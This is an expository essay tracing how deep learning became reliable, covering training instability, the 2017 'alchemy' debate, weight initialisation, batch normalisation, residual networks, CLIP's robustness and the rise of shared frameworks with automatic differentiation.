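# How machine learning research moved from unstable prototypes to reliable systems, and what drove it

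## What reliability means for a learning system, and how things stood around 2015

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Around 2015 its most promising branch, deep learning, gave striking results in recognising images and speech, but many of its systems worked only when the people who built them ran them. Training runs failed for no visible reason, results changed when someone else repeated the work, and impressive demonstrations often broke down in ordinary use. In late 2026, very large numbers of people rely on descendants of those prototypes to answer questions and write software, and some people ride in cars that such systems drive. The systems still fail, sometimes in ways an engineer of 2015 would recognise. Knowing how much of the change came from bigger computers, and how much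 from better data, software or ideas, would help anyone trying to guess what comes next.

### Training a neural network

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula takes in a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers, combines that list with the parameters in layer after layer of multiplication and addition, and produces an answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a cat. A model is the formula together with one particular set of parameter values.

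Training starts with random parameters, so the model's first answers are useless. A second formula, the loss, measures the gap between the model's answers and the right ones as a single number. The gradient, calculated using calculus, gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. The training program moves every parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with another handful of examples, perhaps millions of times. This is stochastic gradient descent, which Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, describes as making small adjustments to the parameters based on the errors in the output.

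Somebody has to choose certain settings, called hyperparameters, before the run begins. Kartik Chandra and his co-authors, explaining their work on the subject to AIhub (2022), compared them to the oven temperature and cooking time of a cake. The most important is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the steps are too small, training is slow; if they are too large, the parameters overshoot and the loss may rise sharply. Chance also affects training, through the starting parameters and the order of the examples, both of which are determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed should produce similar results, but around 2015 they often did not.

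### Two kinds of reliability

Training reliability is the degree to which a training run gives the expected result when repeated or scaled up, without manual intervention. Reliability in use is the degree to which a finished system consistently does its task correctly on inputs from outside the laboratory. A system can have one kind of reliability without the other.

Users of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could get a reliable model from an unreliable training process. They fine-tuned BERT, which meant giving the ready-made model a short extra round of training on their own task. With the larger version of BERT and a small set of examples, some runs went well, while others, identical except for the random seed, ended no better than a program that always guesses the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow recount in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*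 (2020) that BERT's developers restarted the process several times and kept the model that scored best. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) describes the same habit among practitioners generally. The selected model could work well, and its users didn't need to know about the discarded runs.

The opposite case is harder to spot. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the seed. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. But they behaved quite differently from one another on stress tests, which evaluate a model on, for example, altered inputs or one subgroup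 of patients at a time.

Their explanation is that many different models fit the training data equally well and also score the same on held-out data, so the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They contrast this with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any accurate model trained on those pictures would have relied on them too. With underspecification, the defect varies from one training run to the next, and the held-out score doesn't reveal it.

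*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability in use into four parts, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure can be deadly: consistency between repeated runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability (whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). The paper deliberately measures these separately from ability. For a task with success rate p, its score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², which is highest both for a program that always succeeds and for one that always fails. This separation is sensible for diagnosis, but users also need the program to succeed.

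### Repeated steps and repeated attempts

Most useful jobs take many steps, and small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step job about 37%.

Engineers count such rates in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that turning a demonstration into a product is a "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and Karpathy was not sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in his five years there. If it is roughly right, most of the work remains when a demonstration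 succeeds nine times in ten.

If p is the success rate per step, solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln s / ln p, the number of steps in the longest job that a system can finish with success rate s. For a 50% chance of finishing, a system at 99% per step can manage about 69 steps, and one at 99.9% about 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a test made of single questions, but it allows jobs ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes this effect.

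Both readings assume that failures are independent and that the system never repairs a mistake. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction on AI agents, programs that carry out a task by taking actions in other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, so it should have completed about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depends on. The rest probably comes from correlation, since a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later ones.

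Recovery from mistakes would also raise the success rate above p^n, but it is far from automatic. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate the full records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes. Still, p^n is best treated as a baseline, and how far real systems depart from it has to be measured.

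An average success rate doesn't show how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. Two other measures help to show this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. Suppose two systems each succeed on 70% of attempts. One always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 70%. The other has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass@8 is above 99.9% and its pass^8 is about 6%.

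To estimate pass^k and pass@k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For each task, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks. A task with seven successes in ten runs has an estimated pass^2 of 47% and an estimated pass@2 of 93%.

Which of the two matters depends on whether anything can pick out the good attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 small problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, when automatic tests were used to identify correct programs. A further-trained version solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests selected the program, but 44.5% when the researchers chose the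 program to which the model gave the highest average probability. When an agent issues refunds or books flights, a failed attempt usually has consequences even if the agent can try again.

### Four possible drivers

Four things could have raised these numbers. Scale is the amount of computation used for training, and the accompanying model size. Data means the amount, variety and quality of the examples. Tooling covers the software, hardware operations, monitoring and shared code that people use to build and run systems. Algorithms are the model designs, training objectives and optimisation methods.

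These drivers are hard to separate, because how useful each one is depends on the others. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once. He believed that using 64 processors instead of one would make the networks useful, but he later estimated that they needed about a million times more computing power. Faster chips supplied much of that, but training also required software that could make many machines work on one network. Google's DistBelief did this, and researchers used it to train a network a hundred times larger than earlier ones, a result that is hard to credit to scale or tooling alone.

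Data and algorithms depend on each other in the same way. Google AI's *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* (2018) recalls a 2007 paper in which Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet showed that, when examples are plentiful and computing time is short, doing a little computation on each of many examples works better than doing a lot on a few. Large datasets therefore made stochastic gradient descent, an old and crude method, the right choice.

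More recently, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated the sources of efficiency gains in training language models. Most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that were the same at any scale and totaled less than tenfold. Two changes accounted for 88% of the estimated gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of computation: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. Both give larger gains when a developer has more computation. The 88% figure depends on extrapolation, but if the pattern holds, the contribution of algorithms can't be cleanly separated from that of scale.

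People can misjudge the cause of even a well-known fault. BERT's failed fine-tuning runs were mostly due to the training algorithm, though researchers commonly blamed small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned with 25 seeds on each, and failures became more common. But when they trained for as many steps as on the full data, the failures almost disappeared. The problem lay in the optimiser, a refinement of gradient descent called Adam, which BERT's developers had used without its "bias correction". That correction shrinks the early steps; with the usual settings, the tenth step is about 15% of the size it would have without the correction. Restoring it and training for longer made the results far steadier.

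### The "alchemy" dispute

Researchers were complaining about this at the time. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won the test-of-time award at NIPS, the field's leading conference. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that it relied more and more on tricks that work well but that nobody understands.

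In one example from the talk, a training job broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The talk also cited two reports from users of TensorFlow, Google's deep learning software, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution. Another example was a network of only two layers on which gradient descent failed to reach even a local minimum, a point from which no small step lowers the loss. The talk also noted that no one could explain why batch normalisation, a popular technique for steadying training, worked so well.

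Within days, Rahimi and Recht (2017) took back part of the first example in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. The new rounding had turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero, so the fault was in the software and not the algorithm. The example is still nearly as good as evidence of how things stood, since two experts had mistaken a bug for a property of the method. Rahimi and Recht also pointed out that practitioners adjust their models until the usual optimisers can fit them, so a faster optimiser may well give worse results on those models.

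Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, thought the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argues that working devices nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun also thought the attitude behind the charge was dangerous. He said it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because they lacked mathematical guarantees. Researchers had turned instead to methods they could prove theorems about, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they fell somewhere else.

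The two sides were closer than the tone suggests. Rahimi and Recht said in their addendum that by rigour they chiefly meant better controlled experiments, like those physicists run, rather than more theorems. Their complaint also went beyond results that failed to repeat. Hutson noted in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a news article in *Science*, that reproducibility is a separate problem; a method can give the same results every time without anyone knowing why it works. LeCun has so far been right that working methods come before theory. In 2026 Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still described extraordinary capabilities reached largely by "alchemical" experimentation. But the repair of BERT's fine-tuning supports Rahimi and Recht, because it came from the kind of simple controlled experiment they had asked for.

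The following summer, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) examined the field's papers rather than its methods in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They listed four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify where an improvement came from, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words that suggest more than the results show. They too used batch normalisation as an example. Its inventors had explained it by a loosely defined "internal covariate shift", and later authors repeated the explanation as established fact.

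The second habit matters most for explaining what drove progress. Researchers would change several things at once and credit the most novel change, without an ablation study (removing one change at a time) to show which of them had improved the results. Lipton and Steinhardt's best example is a re-examination by Gábor Melis and colleagues of a series of published advances in language modelling. The gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, and with equally careful tuning the plain LSTM, hardly altered since 1997, beat the newer models that were meant to improve on it. Lipton and Steinhardt worked in the field themselves, included their own papers among the bad examples, and granted that standards of reproducibility had risen a great deal in ten years. They gave examples but did not measure how common the habits were, so they cannot show that the habits were spreading. Their examples are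 still enough to show that a paper's own explanation of why its method worked is a poor guide to the causes of progress.

### Why these eight cases

Longer histories are a better guide, because a change that mattered should still matter after other people adopt it. Training became dependable at different dates and by different routes for image classifiers, image generators, language-model pre-training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, the choice of random seed could once decide the result. Another case, research software, supplies tools that all the others use. For chat assistants, self-driving cars and software agents, the harder question is whether the finished system works reliably in use.

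The eight cases include self-driving cars and software agents partly because neither was a quick success. Convincing demonstrations of self-driving came long before any public service, and agents have improved faster in ability than in consistency. If all eight cases had been quick successes, anything they had in common would look like a cause. A factor that was just as plentiful where reliability came late, or has not fully arrived, cannot be the whole explanation.

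## Image classifiers: making deep networks trainable

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category, such as "payphone" or "rocking chair", from a fixed list. A 2012 result on this task led most computer-vision researchers to turn to deep learning, and over the next three years they used it to work out how to train networks with many layers.

### AlexNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that colleagues doubted the algorithms of the day could use so many pictures. Li wanted millions, and calculated that a team of undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label them. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, cut this to two years. The finished collection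 had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people had looked at each image.

From 2010 Li ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. Entries using an older method, the support vector machine, won the first two rounds, and the second winner barely improved on the first. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 85% of the test pictures, ten percentage points more than for the 2011 winner.

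Little in AlexNet's design was new. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of parameters, called filters, at every position in a picture, so that it can recognise a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. Yann LeCun had developed such networks about 20 years earlier, and banks had used them to read cheques, but AlexNet was much larger. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters in eight layers, whereas LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 in seven. The team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics chips made for video games, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor.

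New methods also helped. Krizhevsky and colleagues used "non-saturating" units to speed up training. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple curve to the sum. Older networks used an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large sums, where its gradient is close to zero and learning nearly stops. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead uses max(0, x), which never flattens for positive sums. A second method, dropout, switches off random units during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training pictures. Still, the old design had gone mostly unused because labelled pictures and fast chips were lacking, so data and scale are the most likely main causes of this first success.

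### Why deeper networks would not train

Beyond a certain depth, training stalled or diverged. More layers should have helped, since each layer can combine the patterns found by the one before.

The basic reason deep networks were hard to train is that each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal passing through it by some factor. If that factor is 0.8, the signal shrinks to about 1/70,000 of its original size after 50 layers (0.8^50). If the factor is 1.2, the signal grows about 9,100-fold. The gradient has the same problem in reverse, because it is calculated from the last layer back to the first and multiplied by another factor at each layer. With a vanishing gradient, the early layers hardly learn at all, and with an exploding one, the parameters soon become too large for the computer to store.

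Researchers used manual workarounds to train deep networks. Training for VGG, a leading network of 2014, began with a shallower network, whose parameters became the starting point for deeper ones. Other researchers attached extra classifiers to the middle layers so that some gradient would enter the network there. Both methods worked, but they took extra effort, and the results depended on the skill of the person applying them.

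### Choosing the starting parameters

A more general fix is to change the random parameters that the network starts with. Researchers usually drew them all from a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.01, whatever the size of the layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated what the spread should be instead in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*.

Suppose a unit multiplies each of its n inputs x by a random parameter w, with an average of zero, and adds up the results to get y. If all these numbers are independent, the variance of y (the square of its standard deviation, and so a measure of the signal's size) is

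Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E(x²),

where E(x²) is the average squared input. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had treated each layer as passing on its sums unchanged. In that case E(x²) equals the variance of the previous layer's sums, and the signal keeps its size if n · Var(w) = 1. But a ReLU turns all negative sums, about half of them, into zero. This halves E(x²), so the condition becomes

½ · n · Var(w) = 1, or Var(w) = 2/n.

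Applying the same reasoning to the gradient gives almost the same rule. For example, a unit that reads a 3 × 3 patch across 64 filters has 576 inputs, so the right standard deviation is √(2/576), or about 0.059. The customary 0.01 was nearly six times too small. He and colleagues multiplied these errors across the layers of a VGG network with ten convolutional layers and found that, with the customary value, the gradient reaching the second layer would be about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule.

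The factor of two between the rules also compounds with depth. In a ReLU network, the Glorot–Bengio rule shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. In the Microsoft team's experiments, a 22-layer network trained under either rule, but a 30-layer network stalled completely under the older rule and trained under the new one.

However, the 30-layer network was less accurate than a similar network with 14 layers. Its top guess was wrong on 38.56% of ImageNet pictures, against 33.82% for the shallower network. The team had fixed the vanishing signal, so some other problem with depth was making the results worse.

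### Batch normalisation

Training changes the parameters, so good starting values guarantee a well-sized signal only at the start. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), also from February 2015, proposed correcting the signal at every training step.

A training program processes examples in small groups called mini-batches. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the m values x₁ to xₘ that the unit produces across the mini-batch, and does the following:

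1. Find their mean, μ.
2. Find their variance, σ², the average of (xᵢ − μ)².
3. Rescale each value to x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Output yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β, where γ and β are two further parameters that the network learns.

If the values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer doubled all four values, the rescaled values would be the same, so growth or shrinkage no longer builds up from layer to layer. The last step lets the network set a different mean and spread if that works better. In ordinary use, the network may receive a single picture instead of a mini-batch, so it uses averages saved from training.

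Google's Inception network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With batch normalisation it needed 13.3 million. Ioffe and Szegedy then raised the learning rate fivefold and made several other changes, including removing dropout, and the figure fell to 2.1 million. Their well-known claim of a 14-fold saving therefore belongs to the whole package, and batch normalisation alone gave a factor of 2.3. (Together with other improvements, such savings eventually cut the computation needed for AlexNet-level accuracy 44-fold.)

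For reliability, batch normalisation's tolerance of higher learning rates matters more than its faster training. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its parameters grew past the largest number the computer could represent. With batch normalisation, even a thirtyfold increase worked, and it gave the highest accuracy of all, 74.8%. An engineer could now choose a poor learning rate and still get a usable model.

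Batch normalisation made training more reliable but introduced milder reliability problems of its own. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) lists its drawbacks. The network's output for one training picture depends on which others are in the same mini-batch, and the method works poorly when mini-batches are very small. Practitioners also found batch-normalised networks hard to reproduce exactly on different hardware, and traced many subtle bugs to the method, especially when they spread training over several machines.

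### Residual connections

By late 2015, researchers could train networks with dozens of layers, but the extra layers still made them perform worse. The Microsoft team returned to this problem that December in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

Their key experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, all small, in ten classes. They trained "plain" networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, all with batch normalisation and the new starting rule. The 56-layer network ended with a higher error than the 20-layer one on both the training and test pictures. This rules out overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. An overfitted network would have done well on the training pictures.

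The result is strange because the deeper network can do anything the shallower one can. One could copy the 20 trained layers into it and set the other 36 to pass their input on unchanged, and the error would be the same. A solution at least as good therefore existed, but gradient descent failed to find it. Vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because the team checked the gradients in their plain networks and found them a healthy size. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network did worse than an 18-layer one, and training for three times as long did not fix the problem. The team suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not determine why.

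Their remedy was to make passing the input on unchanged the easy option. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input x to its output:

y = F(x) + x.

Here F(x) is whatever the layers in the block calculate. If their parameters are all zero, the block simply returns x, so the layers need to learn only the difference, or residual, between their input and the desired output. The addition needs no new parameters and almost no computing time, which makes for a clean comparison. On ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the first guess was wrong came out as follows:

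| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcut connection sped up learning but barely changed the final error. With the connection, a 34-layer network had a lower error than an 18-layer one, whereas without it the deeper network did worse. On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A combination of six residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 3.57% of the test images.

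Two smaller results in the paper are better evidence of reliable training than its headline scores. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the 110-layer network five times, and the test errors averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. Their usual learning rate was slightly too high for this network at the start, so they used a lower one for about the first 400 steps. But starting at the usual rate only delayed learning, and the network still reached a similar accuracy.

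Very deep networks could then be trained, so depth became a design choice with costs and benefits. A 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty to an error below 0.1% on its training images, but it did worse on the test images than the 110-layer network. The team blamed overfitting, since the network was very large for such a small dataset.

### Why does batch normalisation work?

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation works by reducing what they called "internal covariate shift". When training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Batch normalisation holds the mean and variance of those inputs fixed. They showed that, in a small network for reading handwritten digits, the inputs to a typical unit varied less with the method than without it.

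Batch normalisation came with steadier inputs and better training, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. A few months after the "alchemy" talk, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They added random noise to the signals just after batch normalisation and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, so that later layers received less steady inputs than in a network with no normalisation. If steadier inputs were the cause, training should have suffered badly, but it was almost as good as with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than without.

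"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) used a broader definition of internal covariate shift: how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it.

Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. In an ordinary deep network the loss can change abruptly, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. They found that gradients in the normalised network changed far less along the direction of a step, by close to a factor of 100 early in training, which makes larger steps safe. They supported this with proofs for a single normalised layer, and showed that other ways of rescaling the signal smooth the loss and help training about as much, even though they leave the layer inputs less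 steady.

The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, but the evidence for smoothness is less complete. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found that being able to use a larger learning rate has minimal benefits when mini-batches are small, so it can't fully explain why batch normalisation helps. They identified a different benefit for residual networks. At the start of training, batch normalisation shrinks F(x) relative to x by a factor of roughly the square root of the network's depth, so every block begins by passing on its input almost unchanged. They then chose starting parameters that produce the same effect, and could train deep residual networks without any normalisation.

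Textbooks still disagree about why batch normalisation works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says it solves the problem of internal covariate shift, while *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the covariate-shift and smoothness explanations complementary, and the smoothness one easier to test. Researchers are also still finding unintended effects. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), subtracting the mean stops parameters from drifting steadily towards negative values.

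Brock and colleagues at DeepMind used earlier research on what batch normalisation does to try to replace it. They listed four benefits: it shrinks the residual branch, prevents the average signal from drifting, adds noise that reduces overfitting, and permits large mini-batches. Then they supplied each by other means. For large mini-batches they invented adaptive gradient clipping. Whenever the ratio of the gradient's size, ‖G‖, to the size of the parameters it is about to change, ‖W‖, exceeds a limit λ, this method scales the gradient down until the ratio equals λ. Their largest network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for models trained without extra data, and a smaller one matched a leading batch-normalised network while training up to 8.7 times faster.

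Transformers, the design behind today's language models, mostly use a relative called layer normalisation, which takes the mean and variance within a single example. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that its overall effect resembles an S-shaped curve, and replaced it with

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β,

where α, γ and β are learned. The function tanh leaves small values nearly alone and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1, with no mean or variance to calculate. A standard image transformer scored 82.5% with it and 82.3% with layer normalisation, and language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters ended training with losses within 0.01 of the usual ones. When the team left out the squeezing, training failed partway through. Later in the year *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) described a similar curve, found by a large search, that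 beat layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA.

But DyT does not work everywhere. When Zhu and colleagues used it in place of batch normalisation in a 50-layer residual network, accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 68.9%. What a network needs from normalisation evidently depends on the rest of its design, and nobody has an explanation that covers every case. Engineers relied on normalisation for years before anyone could say why it worked, which LeCun argued is the usual order. He co-wrote the DyT paper, as did Kaiming He, the first author of both Microsoft papers. The controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht had asked for were still useful, because they showed which parts of the method were unnecessary.

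### Pictures from outside the test set

By 2015, one of the Microsoft team's entries had slightly outscored a trained human annotator. It left the right label out of its top five guesses on 4.94% of test pictures, against 5.1% for the annotator. The team warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since its classifiers still made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. The test pictures also came from the same source as the training pictures, so the score measured reliability on a rather narrow set of inputs.

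In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, one of the two "alchemy" authors, and his colleagues tested how narrow the classifiers' success was by building a second test set, ImageNetV2, as a reproduction of the first. The two sets differ mainly in details of how online workers helped select the pictures, and people do equally well on both. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. Years of research on new algorithms had not closed this kind of gap.

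In 2021 OpenAI's model CLIP lost only about 6 points. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web, rather than from human labels on a fixed list. It was trained to match the pictures in each batch to their captions, an objective that researchers call contrastive. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category and picking the closest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) emphasises that this training is much easier to scale than labelling by hand and lets a model take on new categories without further training.

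CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that its robustness could have had several causes. Fang and colleagues considered five: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of language in training, the use of language when classifying, and the contrastive objective. To compare models fairly they used a measure called effective robustness. More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so one first fits a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the old one, using ordinary ImageNet models. The effective robustness of a model f is then

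ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)).

For instance, if ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of training images as the explanation for effective robustness. Training a model on a random subset of a dataset lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

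To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both labels and captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these pictures and captions with CLIP's contrastive objective, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The caption-trained model was no more robust than the label-trained one.

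In a second experiment, the team took the opposite approach and first trained a model on about 15 million varied Flickr pictures without their captions. They then searched the captions for category names, turned these into ordinary labels, and finished training on the labels without the rest of the text. This model did about as well as one trained in CLIP's way on the same collection. Further tests found that the contrastive objective and the use of language when classifying had little effect. The remaining explanation was the pictures themselves, which were far more varied than ImageNet's.

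The evidence is good because each comparison changes only one thing, but its main weakness is its small scale. The best caption-trained model in the first experiment reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the original CLIP, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that language would not start to matter at hundreds of millions of pictures. The experiments also can't show which kinds of variety made the difference, and they cover only models from 2022 and earlier.

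Even so, CLIP's training method mattered, because it could learn from captions that the pictures already had. Without such a method, OpenAI would have had no practical way to use 400 million images. The ImageNet team had needed two years, and three paid people per picture, to label 14 million.

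## Research software: from private code to shared frameworks

By 2016, a researcher could add batch normalisation or a residual connection to a network with a few lines of code. In 2012, a researcher who wanted a new kind of layer had to derive its gradient on paper, then write one routine to calculate the layer's output and another to calculate the gradient, often in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips. Alex Krizhevsky did this for AlexNet and published the code as cuda-convnet. Other people could reuse his layers, but anyone who wanted a different one had to derive the gradient and write the routines themselves.

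Shared frameworks took over both jobs. A framework is a library of ready-made network parts that also calculates gradients and runs the computations on suitable chips. Dean dates Torch, one of the earliest frameworks, to 2003 and Theano, which derived gradients automatically, to 2010. Caffe, from Berkeley, let users describe a network in a text file and share trained parameters. Google released TensorFlow in 2015. PyTorch, developed mainly at Facebook, appeared in an early version in 2016 and launched publicly in January 2017.

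### Automatic differentiation

A framework can find the gradient of almost any network because networks consist of simple operations, such as adding and multiplying. The framework's developers write down the derivative of each operation once, and the chain rule of calculus combines them. Take the function

f(x, y) = (xy + y)²

at x = 3 and y = 2. The forward pass calculates the answer and stores each intermediate result:

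1. a = xy = 6
2. b = a + y = 8
3. f = b² = 64

The backward pass starts from f and finds how fast f changes with each earlier quantity:

1. Since f = b², the derivative of f with respect to b is 2b = 16.
2. Since b = a + y, a small change in a changes b by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to a is also 16. The y in this sum contributes 16 as well.
3. Since a = xy, a small change in x changes a by y times as much, so the derivative with respect to x is 16 × 2 = 32. The y in this product contributes 16 × 3 = 48.
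4. Because y affects f in two places, its contributions add up to 16 + 48 = 64.

As a check, raising y from 2 to 2.01 raises f from 64 to about 64.64, which is 64 times the change in y.

The backward pass usually takes only a few times as much computation as the forward pass, however many parameters there are. Estimating the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and recalculating the loss would have taken 60 million forward passes for a single training step of AlexNet. Computing gradients with a backward pass is a decades-old method, which researchers call backpropagation when they apply it to neural networks. Frameworks removed the need to derive gradients by hand, which had been a common source of mistakes. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, lists missing gradients among the main reasons attempts to re-create published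 methods failed. Many papers gave a loss function without its gradient, and when Raff derived the gradient himself, the results did not match.

### Fixed graphs and graphs built as the code runs

To run the backward pass, a framework needs a computational graph, a record of which operations produced which results. In Theano and early TensorFlow, the programmer described the whole graph first, and the framework then prepared it and ran data through it. Because the whole graph was available in advance, the framework could merge some operations, save memory, and send the same graph to a phone or a data centre. But the description contained no actual numbers, so an ordinary print command could not show an intermediate result. Errors often appeared only when the graph ran, far from the line that had caused them.

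PyTorch builds the graph while the code runs, as a smaller framework called Chainer had done earlier. Each line of Python produces its result immediately, and the framework records the operation. A loop can run once for each word in a sentence, so a seven-word sentence can add seven steps to the graph and a longer one can add more. Programmers can pause the program anywhere and inspect the numbers with ordinary tools. The drawback is slower execution, because the framework has less chance to optimise operations without having the whole graph in advance.

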